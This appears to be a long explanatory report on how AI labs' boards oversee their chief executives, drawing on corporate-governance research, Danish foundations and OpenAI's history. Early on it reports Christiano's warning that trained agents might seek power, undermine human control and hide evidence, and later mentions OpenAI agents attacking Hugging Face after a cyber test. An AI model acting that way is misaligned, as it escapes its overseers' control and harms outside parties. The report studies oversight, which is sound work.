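Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 because he thought humans might soon lose control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these estimates subjective.

Christiano's argument has two parts. The first is that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thought algorithms could progress more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared. The second is that rewarding agents for completing tasks during training might lead them to seek power, undermine human control and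 hide the evidence if doing so earns more reward. He thought recent incidents showed that this was no longer just theoretical.

He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", including by slowing development if necessary. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

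Christiano has advantages that Toner lacked. He led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Technical staff therefore have reason to take his objections seriously. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

He also helped oversee Anthropic, a competitor, as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Foundation's announcement describes his work for OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the US government but omits this role. His experience as a trustee should help him compare the two companies' approaches to safety, though he may know things about Anthropic that he cannot share with OpenAI.

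His government job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation creates a more immediate conflict. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from OpenAI matters. Otherwise he could see confidential test results from OpenAI's competitors and influence what the government concluded about them. This means the center loses a leading expert's help with its tests. The published terms restrict only his government work and do not cover whether he will leave the room when OpenAI's directors discuss their dealings with the center.

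Other safety researchers disagreed about Christiano's decision to join the OpenAI board. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, and that by joining OpenAI Christiano was committing not to speak honestly about it. Another commenter thought it sensible for some people to give up speaking publicly in return for influence inside powerful institutions while others remained independent. A third asked why anyone should have to choose between influence and speaking publicly.

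Christiano's history partly supports the critics. When asked, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing employees, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. He also said he had no OpenAI equity, either then or when he joined the government. Several commenters discussed his softer tone as a director, although one still found the statement starker than his earlier writing. If the committee approves a release that he considers reckless, outsiders may learn of his objection only if he resigns and explains why.

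### Independent of investors, but of one another?

Toner, McCauley, Karnofsky and Christiano have all moved in circles close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its money into reducing risks from AI. Critics of the 2023 board argued that directors from these circles might not be independent of one another, even if they were independent of investors.

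Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and she and McCauley both worked for think tanks that it funded. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath, she linked Toner through Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky to Daniela and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy.

Shared beliefs can weaken a board even if every director acts in good faith. Suppose three directors each judge a difficult question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time. If they have learned from the same people and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single director. Shared loyalties can also make directors' motives harder to trust. Toner may have supported the proposed merger with Anthropic because she thought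 it best for the mission, but her ties to Karnofsky made that harder for OpenAI's employees to believe.

The objection is a weak explanation of the dismissal itself. Sutskever and D'Angelo came from the technology industry, and the motion needed both their votes to pass. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, supplied much of the evidence.

Defenders of such directors can also point out that few people have studied catastrophic risks from AI for years, and that Open Philanthropy has funded many of them. Excluding everyone with a connection to it would rule out much of the available expertise. People in this community also disagree with one another, as the argument over Christiano's appointment shows. Silicon Valley executives share friends, investors and assumptions as well, and D'Angelo and Altman both own stakes in a company that sells chips to OpenAI. The sensible remedy is to mix directors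 from different backgrounds and have them abstain when a particular tie matters, as Toner's tie arguably did in the talks with Anthropic.

### Expert directors at banks

Banks offer a larger test of whether expertise makes directors more careful. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studied US banks before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, by both balance-sheet and share-price measures. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it.

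By contrast, banks with a higher share of independent directors had lower market-based measures of risk from 2001 to 2008, according to an earlier version of the research, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010). A bank's board could therefore look independent and well qualified even though its directors' expertise was associated with more risk-taking.

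Minton and colleagues thought the experts had supported risks that made sense for shareholders at the time. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's bets succeed, while depositors, creditors or taxpayers bear some of the losses when the bank fails. Directors who understood finance would have been better at finding such bets. The researchers also found that their results were not explained by powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

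Shareholders' interests may not fully explain why banks with more financial expertise on their boards take more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, examined 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Customers own these banks as members, so the boards face less pressure from a share price. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards still took more risk, and they did not perform better. Froneberg and colleagues suggested that overconfident business people on the boards were to blame.

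Both studies found associations, which do not prove that expert directors caused the risk. Banks with complicated businesses may already have been riskier and recruited experts for that reason. The bank researchers could compare many institutions through a crisis that revealed which had taken too much risk. A similar comparison is harder for frontier AI because only a few companies build the models and their boards keep changing.

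The warning about incentives also applies to AI. A director who understands a technology can use that knowledge to stop a dangerous project or to justify going ahead, and good results in the years before a disaster do not show which the director is doing. But safety researchers differ from the banks' financial experts in both expertise and incentives. Christiano's expertise is in how AI systems could cause harm, he owns no OpenAI shares, and OpenAI's directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' interests on questions of safety. Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi are closer to the bankers in the study, since they understand the business and their own companies gain when it grows.

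## What does the record of other boards show?

Economists have studied the boards of thousands of companies without finding good evidence that small or independent boards produce better results. Who was chief executive when a director joined seems to matter more. Boards with many directors who joined under the current chief executive are less likely to remove him when results are bad, even if those directors count as independent. Charities that control companies are a closer match for OpenAI, and one of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, replaced most of a large drug company's board in 2025. Google, Meta and xAI also have outside directors, but no independent body chooses them.

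### Do small or independent boards perform better?

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, compared 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. He measured success by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after he allowed for their size, industry, growth opportunities and the shares insiders owned. Their chief executives also faced a stronger threat of dismissal. The usual explanation is that a large group is hard to coordinate, and each member can leave awkward questions to somebody else.

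The pattern may not hold for companies like AI labs. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2007), in *Boards*, found that Q fell as the board grew in simple companies but rose in complex ones, where extra outside directors accounted for the gain. In companies that spend heavily on research, they found some evidence that Q rose with the share of insiders on the board, perhaps because outsiders cannot easily match insiders' knowledge. A frontier AI lab is complex and research-heavy, so on this evidence it should have a fairly large board that includes some of its own scientists. However, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), earlier studies used crude measures of complexity, such as a company's size or number of business segments, which may reflect other differences between companies.

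In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) followed 934 of the largest US companies from 1985 to 1995 and scored each board by its share of independent directors minus its share of insiders. Companies with more independent boards did no better over the long run. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped. In the version published in 2002, they pointed to the energy company Enron, which collapsed although eleven of its fourteen directors were independent.

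Their score is based on directors' formal status, so it does not distinguish a director who challenges the chief executive from one who is his friend. It may also make independence look worse than it is. If struggling companies recruit independent directors, those directors will often be associated with bad results they did not cause.

The answer also depends on the period. Using data from 1998 to 2007, Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that companies with more independent boards tended to have worse operating performance before 2002, when Congress and the stock exchanges tightened the rules on boards, and better performance afterwards.

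Past performance might account for much of this confusion. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, tested that idea on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. They worked in three stages:

1. They repeated the usual comparison, which ignores any effect of a company's earlier results on its present board. As in earlier studies, larger boards went with worse performance.
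2. They added past performance to the comparison. The estimated effects of size and independence both shrank by more than 90%, and neither could any longer be told apart from zero.
3. They used each company's earlier boards and results to predict changes in its board, and checked whether the predicted changes went with better or worse performance. They found no relation with size or independence.

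The third stage is the most convincing, but it can miss a real effect if the past is a poor predictor of changes in the board. Wintoki and colleagues also acknowledged that an unmeasured factor that changed over time could have affected both boards and performance. Their result is a good reason to doubt that shrinking a board will raise profits, but it does not show that size never matters, least of all for a board of three or six, which is small by the standards of large companies.

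*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, a survey by Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), explains that regulators could help by limiting the size of boards if large boards cause low profits, but that a limit would be useless or even harmful if something else causes both. The survey finds that companies with more outside directors were no more profitable. However, boards that were smaller or had more outside directors made different, and arguably better, decisions about acquisitions, pay and replacing the chief executive.

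### Why do successful chief executives face weaker boards?

If results shape boards, somebody has to explain how. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modeled the relationship as a bargain. A simplified version has four steps:

1. The chief executive runs the company for a while, and the results tell the directors something about his ability.
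2. He and the directors bargain, openly or not, over his pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. If he looks much better than any likely successor, he can hold out for more money and friendlier directors.
3. The directors decide whether to examine his ability more closely. This costs them time and goodwill, and directors who are less independent of him dislike doing it more.
4. If they look and conclude that a successor would be better, they replace him. If they don't look, he stays.

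A hypothetical example shows why success alone weakens oversight, even before friendlier directors join the board. Suppose a good chief executive would earn the company $20 million a year more than a likely successor, and a poor one $20 million less. The directors think their chief executive has a 60% chance of being good. If they keep him without looking further, the company's expected gain is $4 million (60% of $20 million minus 40% of $20 million). If they could find out for certain through an inquiry, they would keep him only if he was good, and the expected gain would rise to $12 million. The inquiry is worth the difference, $8 million.

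After several excellent years, the directors put the chance that he is good at 95%. Keeping him without an inquiry is now worth $18 million and holding one first is worth $19 million, so the inquiry adds only $1 million. If it would cost $3 million in fees, lost time and bad feeling, sensible directors would have ordered it in the first case but would skip it now. If he has also used his bargaining power to bring friends onto the board, they will find an inquiry more unpleasant, which weakens oversight further even though nobody has done anything improper.

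Hermalin's model predicts that companies add independent directors after poor results, as Bhagat and Black found, and that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. By Hermalin's own assessment, there was strong evidence by 2003 for five of the model's eight predictions, and he knew of no tests of the other three.

Graham, Kim and Leary (2020), in *CEO-board dynamics*, tested the model on a much longer record, from 1920 to 2011. Boards became more independent when a new chief executive took over and less independent during that executive's tenure, especially after strong performance. But the effect of tenure was small, and boards mostly stayed as they were. When companies hired a chief executive from outside, independence fell at first and rose later, which the model does not predict.

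Altman fits the model in one respect. He had the bargaining power to return in November 2023 because OpenAI's staff and largest investor did not believe anyone else could run the company as well. But the directors in the model care only about how well the chief executive runs the business, while OpenAI's directors were asking whether he told them the truth. The launch of ChatGPT could make him look more commercially able without making his statements to the board more reliable. The model's directors would stop investigating when the business is doing well, but directors with a safety mission may have the most reason to investigate then.

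### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Since board vacancies are filled through bargaining, it may help to look at when each director joined. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counted a director as "co-opted" if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office. It covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US stocks, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual tests, but 47% of all directors had joined under the current chief executive.

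Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after their company's stock lags the market. That link was almost two-thirds weaker when the proportion of co-opted directors was one standard deviation (about 32 percentage points) above average, and it nearly vanished when the whole board was co-opted. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more, without tying pay more closely to results, and spent more on buildings and equipment.

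The overall share of independent directors explained very little of the difference in how strictly boards oversaw their chief executives. Oversight tended to be stricter where more independent directors had joined before the chief executive, and laxer where more had joined afterward. This may be why researchers who counted the two groups together, as Bhagat and Black did, found no effect.

Coles and colleagues used a change in listing rules to test whether co-option was the cause. After 2002 the stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, who joined under the sitting chief executive. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it made these boards more co-opted, for reasons that had little to do with how any one company was run. Most of the results held up in this test.

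The main weakness is how the study identifies dismissals. Companies often describe a forced departure as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before 60 as forced out. That will include some people who left for a better job. The test also left out companies that had no such departure during the period, so it used only about 2,150 of more than 18,000 yearly observations.

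Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The table applies the measure to his boards, ignoring his five-day absence in 2023 and not counting Altman himself as a co-opted director.

| Board | Directors | Joined after the chief executive took office | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average company in *Co-opted Boards* | 9.6 | About 4.5 | 47% |
| OpenAI nonprofit, November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| OpenAI Group PBC, September 2026 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
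| OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

Only one director on the board that dismissed Altman had joined under him, which is consistent with the study, but that director, Toner, voted against him. The later figures probably overstate his influence, because Bret Taylor became chair under the 2023 settlement and Paul Christiano took a seat that OpenAI needed to fill to satisfy two attorneys general. But the board elects its own members, Altman has sat on it for most of the appointments since, and Adam D'Angelo is the only other director who was there before 2019.

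The measure would mislead if applied to Anthropic. Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, so nearly every director would count as his choice, including the three whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. The Trust takes the choice of those directors away from him, and on this evidence that is more valuable than labelling them "independent".

### What profits leave out

Most of this research measures profits, share prices, or decisions that affect them, because economists wanted to know whether boards protect shareholders from wasteful or overpaid managers. Companies also publish their financial results every year in a standard form, while nobody publishes a comparable figure for harm that a company avoided causing. Bhagat and Bolton proposed judging boards by the dollar value of the shares their members own, a measure that would give OpenAI's outside directors in 2023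 a score of zero because they owned no equity.

Suppose an AI lab's board delays a model by six months because it might help people make weapons. Revenue falls, and a researcher using these methods records worse performance. Another lab releases a similar model, nothing goes wrong for two years, and the researcher records a success. Even a serious accident would reduce the second company's value only by what investors expected it to cost the company, so the figures would not include damage to everyone else.

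The findings about dismissal apply better to AI labs. Directors who won't remove a chief executive for losing shareholders' money are unlikely to remove one for risking public safety, where the evidence is usually weaker and the share price may be rising. But a board that is strict about financial performance won't necessarily be strict about safety, and it might dismiss a cautious chief executive because caution was expensive.

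### Charities that control companies

When Hermalin and Weisbach wrote their survey, economists had done little work on boards outside ordinary companies. Some of the most useful evidence has since come from Denmark, where nonprofits known as industrial foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, among them the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Founders typically set one up late in life, instead of selling the company or leaving it to their heirs, and cannot take back the shares they give it. Such foundations were common in the United States too until a 1969 tax law barred private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

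Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, explain why economists find foundation-owned companies puzzling. Earlier studies found that these companies were, on average, about as profitable as comparable ones with ordinary investors. Conventional theory predicts that foundation directors will let managers do as they please, because most foundation boards elect their own successors, nobody else can remove them, and directors receive a fixed fee that does not depend on the company's profits. Those who oversee listed companies from a foundation's board also earn about a third of what directors of listed companies earn.

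Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 of these Danish companies. They scored each foundation on how far its governance led directors to look at the company clearly and objectively, as an outside owner would. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. In an earlier version of the research, *Virtual Ownership and Managerial Distance*, Hansmann called this quality "managerial distance". Lecture slides by Thomsen list four things that create it: separate boards for the foundation and the company, a stock-market listing, other shareholders, and foundation ownership of other companies.

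OpenAI has outside shareholders, but it does badly on the rest of that list. Most of the Foundation's directors also govern the company. The company is not yet publicly traded, and it is the only business the Foundation controls.

Hansmann and Thomsen suggested two ways that distance might help. Managers may find it harder to win over directors who are not close to them. Those directors may also come to see themselves as standing in for the founder, with a duty to keep his company successful. Hansmann and Thomsen thought only the second could explain how well the companies do, because it gives directors without a financial stake a reason to care. They admitted that their data could not separate the two explanations.

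Hansmann and Thomsen designed the index themselves and did not offer it as a tested standard of good governance. Better-run companies might also have founders who set up better foundations, although Hansmann and Thomsen argued that the differences in governance came largely from outside causes. Denmark's foundations must publish annual reports and submit to government supervision, which may restrain weak boards.

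Danish foundations also differ from OpenAI's in purpose. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, which is typical, directors must secure the company's future first and give money to good causes out of what remains. Under the OpenAI Foundation's mission, humanity comes first and the company is a means. A director who thinks like an owner is therefore following the charter at a Danish foundation, but may have lost sight of the mission at OpenAI.

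IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study, co-written by David Schröder, of companies in 28 countries. Foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings than the others, while remaining financially competitive. This suggests that directors who don't answer to investors can pursue other goals without ruining the business. But such ratings depend heavily on the policies companies publish, and a careful emissions report costs a company far less than giving up a profitable product.

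### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control over Novo Nordisk in a way that OpenAI's Foundation has never publicly used its own. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The company and the Foundation had replaced the chief executive earlier that year, but then disagreed about the board. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025), the company's directors proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change.

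On October 21 the company's board called a special shareholders' meeting for November 14. The Foundation nominated five people and proposed that its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also chair the company. The only existing directors to stay would be the four elected by employees and Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's investment company. Sørensen was to serve two or three years, help the new management restore growth and find a permanent successor.

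One nominee, a former Pfizer executive, withdrew in November for personal reasons, according to Jacobsen and Rasmussen's Reuters report *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique*. Sørensen still became chair. By March 2026 he was standing for re-election, and the company had nominated two more drug-industry veterans to join him on the board.

The most obvious reason the decision held is that the Foundation had enough votes to act even if the old directors objected. Its investment company, Novo Holdings, owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than those the public can buy (Novo Holdings, 2025).

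OpenAI's directors had all the votes they needed in 2023 too, and they lost. Several other differences helped the Danish foundation:

- **The chief executive was on its side.** The Foundation publicly backed Mike Doustdar, the new chief executive, and his plans. Altman, by contrast, was the person OpenAI's directors were trying to remove.
- **Employees had little leverage.** Doustdar's plan included about 9,000 job cuts. A drug company also owns patents and factories, which keep their value if some of the staff leave.
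- **Investors wanted something to change.** The shares had fallen by about half over the year to February 2026. The Foundation was promising to make the company grow faster, so its aims and theirs largely coincided.
- **It had prepared.** The Foundation announced its reasons, its nominees and the date of the vote on the same day. Sørensen already knew the company and had agreed to take over.

The removal of the previous chief executive is arguably the closer parallel with Altman's, and it also was not reversed. In the bargaining model, though, a manager whose company is falling behind a competitor has little to bargain with. Neither decision shows what would happen if a foundation told a company to give up revenue for the public's sake. If the Novo Nordisk Foundation had ordered the company to withdraw a profitable drug that its managers thought safe, Doustdar, the staff and the investors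 might all have fought the order.

Some shareholders did object. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of Novo Nordisk, abstained on Sørensen's appointment in November and said in March that it would abstain again, citing concerns about shareholder protection. The fund's voting guidelines call for independent boards that avoid conflicts of interest (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, a German-language Dow Jones report). The fund had too few votes to do more than register its disapproval.

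The intervention also brought the two boards closer together. The Foundation could judge the old company board partly because the two boards had different chairs. If growth does not return under Sørensen, the Foundation's directors will have to judge a company board led by their own chair. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings when he became the company's chair, which removed one overlap, and his term is meant to be short. The directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards have no such time limit.

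### Google, Meta and xAI

DeepMind shows how hard it is to create an independent board after selling a company. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, and had considered one that nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

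DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, paid for its computers and in 2019 wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff later did, but there is no public sign that they did so. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

The only outside directors with authority over DeepMind now are on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They can question DeepMind's safety work and replace Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they could replace the directors. No director has a duty to put safety ahead of shareholders' interests.

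Mark Zuckerberg has that power at Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own AI models. He is both chair and chief executive. He owns roughly 13% of the company but holds about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal has failed each time, even though most of the votes cast by investors other than Zuckerberg and his allies have favored it.

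Meta's outside directors can check its accounts, set executives' pay and review deals in which Zuckerberg has a personal interest. They also have the formal power to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could use his shares to elect directors who would bring him back, even without an employees' revolt.

Even the review of personal deals has worked poorly. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth without losing control. A committee of three outside directors negotiated the terms with him and approved them. One of the three was Sue Desmond-Hellmann, now a director on both of OpenAI's boards. When shareholders sued, court filings showed that another member, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had been texting Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial.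 The lawsuit stopped the plan, but people exposed to a risky Meta model would generally not have that remedy.

Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models, through SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public later that year. Public investors can now buy a part of xAI's business, but Musk still controls SpaceX's shareholder votes. SpaceX's outside directors can review its contracts with his other companies, and because SpaceX is listed, they must oversee audits and public disclosures. As at Meta, they keep their seats only as long as the founder wants them to.

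Suing SpaceX's directors may also be harder than suing directors in Delaware. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of shares.

xAI once had a public mission in its legal form. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. It had no charity or trust above it whose consent it would have needed.

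Founder control protects a company from impatient investors. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year on safety grounds and no shareholder could remove him for it, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can't count on that protection. Anthropic's founders have similar protection through Founder LLC, though the Trust elects directors whom the founders cannot vote out. At Meta and SpaceX, the outside directors' influence over safety depends on whether the founder will listen. If he won't, they can at most resign and say why.

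## What would give a small board more real power?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they lacked distance from the company, reliable information, expert help, and a way to make a decision last. Most proposals for stronger boards therefore try to provide these. Boards could get the first three fairly easily. Making a decision last is much harder because it depends on employees, suppliers and rival companies over whom directors have little or no authority.

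### Directors who stay off the company's board

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. *OpenAI Report Card* told California's attorney general in May 2026 that this structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The obvious remedy is more directors who serve only the Foundation. If six of the eleven did, they could replace the company's board without the votes of directors who also sit on it. The Foundation has two, the minimum allowed under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. At Anthropic, none of the trustees is a director of the company.

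Separate directors might know less about the business, but they could attend the company's board meetings without a vote, as Kolter and Christiano do.

Separation may also weaken directors' commitment. Foundations seem to do best when their directors feel like owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gave two reasons to doubt that Anthropic's trustees would feel this way: they serve one-year terms, and two of the first five had already left without being replaced. Longer terms might help, though they would make it harder to drop a poor trustee.

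### Staff who answer to the board

A board can have every right to information and still hear only what the chief executive's appointees choose to pass on. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traced how news of a dangerous model would have reached OpenAI's directors at the time:

1. The preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group.
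2. The group decided whether to take a case to OpenAI's leadership and the board, and could recommend ways to reduce the risk.
3. Leadership decided what to do, and the board could overrule it.

The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year. If the group thought the preparedness team's concerns were unfounded, it could recommend taking no action. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell them when to overrule him.

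Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, would borrow protections from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot remove them without cause, and it funds itself with interest on government securities. At an AI lab, the board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams, and team members would be protected against dismissal. Their budget would come from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth, so that opposing the chief executive would not threaten their pay.

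No frontier lab has publicly adopted all of these measures, and the OpenAI Foundation still has no known safety staff of its own. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, although OpenAI denies dissolving the most recent, the preparedness team. Protecting individual employees would not have prevented these changes unless the board also had to approve closing a team.

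Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow decisions and take money from useful work. Opponents of independent agencies make similar complaints, and American courts have become more sympathetic to those complaints. A board could start more modestly by hiring two or three technical advisers of its own. The advisers could read raw test results and tell directors what to ask, without having any power over the company's engineers.

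### A way for employees to reach directors

In 2023 the evidence against Altman reached the outside directors in a disappearing email because Sutskever feared a leak. Illinois has since created a more orderly route through SB 315, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which requires large AI developers to let employees anonymously report dangers from catastrophic risks or violations of the act. The company must update the employee monthly on how it is handling the report. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee has accused. The law firm Cooley (2026) says California's law also provides for internal reporting.

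Under the rule about accused executives, an employee in 2023 could have reported Altman to the outside directors without the company having to show him the report. But much of what Murati and Sutskever complained about was management, which SB 315 does not cover. The disputed safety review might have been covered.

A quarterly deadline is also far too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber test on June 27, 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. Under the Illinois rule, a concern filed on June 27 could lawfully have taken until the end of September to reach the directors.

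An employee who writes directly to an outside director may not be clearly protected from retaliation either. The act covers reports to the state agency in charge, the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other employees who can investigate or correct the problem. A court might decide that a director has authority over everyone at the company, but few employees would want to risk their jobs on that.

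Companies could give employees a private line to the board's safety committee and promise that managers will not punish anyone for using it. Part-time directors might then receive hundreds of ordinary workplace complaints, so the committee would need staff to sort them. Without a private line, disputes may become public. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote an open letter to its Safety and Security Committee when they no longer had jobs there to lose.

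### Evaluators who report to directors

In a 2024 TED talk, Helen Toner called for outside auditors so that AI companies "aren't just grading their own homework", OODA Loop reported. An evaluator who reports to the board gives directors another account of the company's safety work, which matters most when they have begun to doubt the company's own.

An evaluator that executives choose and can replace next year has a reason to be lenient, even when its fee does not depend on the result. A board committee could choose the evaluator instead, as audit committees at listed American companies choose the accountants who check the books. The government could also license and oversee the organizations that audit frontier developers, as a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, proposes. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

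Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that outside overseers should have more power than an auditor does. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board, which the company launched in 2019 to review its moderation of users' posts. They argue that an oversight body should be able to make decisions that bind the company, choose its own members, and have money that the company cannot take back. It should also apply standards that the company cannot rewrite for convenience, and publish its decisions.

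They are recommending features of the institution they belong to. Meta gives up little when it agrees to restore a deleted post, whereas an order to delay a model could cost a company billions of dollars. A body that could issue such an order would also take over the board's most important decision, so founders who resist a strong board would probably resist this too.

### Surviving the dismissal of a chief executive

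Better information would not have prevented the staff revolt of 2023, but the succession planning that the recruiter Patricia Lenkov recommended afterwards might have helped. A board that reviews possible successors every year can review them again without alerting the chief executive.

A computing supplier could promise in its contract to keep serving the lab for, say, a year after any change of chief executive or board. This would remove part of the leverage that *Amoral Drift* attributes to suppliers who also own a share of the profits. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a promise, though Anthropic needs one less because it has three large suppliers.

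Suppliers would charge for giving up this leverage, and investors might not want the board so well protected. Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, quoted by City Journal, wrote that after 2023 investors would not fund a company that could "self-destruct as easily as OpenAI showed that it could". A lab without investors cannot buy enough computing to stay at the frontier, so its safety-minded board would have little to oversee.

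*AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* argues more broadly against protecting mission-minded directors from investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors, but the relationship later broke down. According to a summary by Governance Intelligence, the paper argues that OpenAI's directors repeated the mistake in 2023 by endangering investors' money and weakening the mission they were trying to protect. It argues instead for a "kill switch", a right for a large majority of investors to remove such directors, and credits Anthropic with having one.

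Anthropic's listing terms appear to have moved most of that power from investors to founders and employees. Either way, directors who know that someone can remove them will be most reluctant to act when a decision is expensive. A kill switch limits both the harm and the good a board can do. Some critics would rather change who holds the power. *We need to democratize AI*, an IAI essay written after the 2023 crisis, described as alarming how much depended on four people who had barely explained themselves. It proposed a more democratic form of corporate governance that could better claim to represent humanity's interests. No frontier lab has given the public control of its board.

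### Changing what people stand to gain

OpenAI's employees would have had less reason to fight for Altman if less of their wealth had depended on the company's value. Paying them only in cash would solve this, but young companies rarely have enough. *Amoral Drift* considers three ways around the problem.

- **Safety-linked shares.** Employees receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Someone due 1,000 shares after three years might get 1,200 in the first case and 500 in the second.
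- **Social responsibility bonds.** The company borrows money and does not have to repay it if it meets its social goals. It can use the loan to pay employees in cash. If it abandons the goals, it owes the money, which reduces everyone's profits.
- **Convertible debt.** Investors lend at a low interest rate, and their loan turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, so they have a reason to support the mission.

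Companies already tie some executives' pay to goals such as cutting carbon emissions, but AI safety is harder to measure. The chapter suggests having an outside body like Anthropic's Trust judge safety performance, since a board that had drifted from its mission could not be trusted to do so. A three-year payment also has little influence on a researcher whose work might cause harm in ten years. Employees who lose shares after an accident have a reason to keep quiet about it, which would undo much of the benefit of a new reporting line.

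Both kinds of debt need lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of safety, and such lenders probably couldn't fund a frontier lab now.

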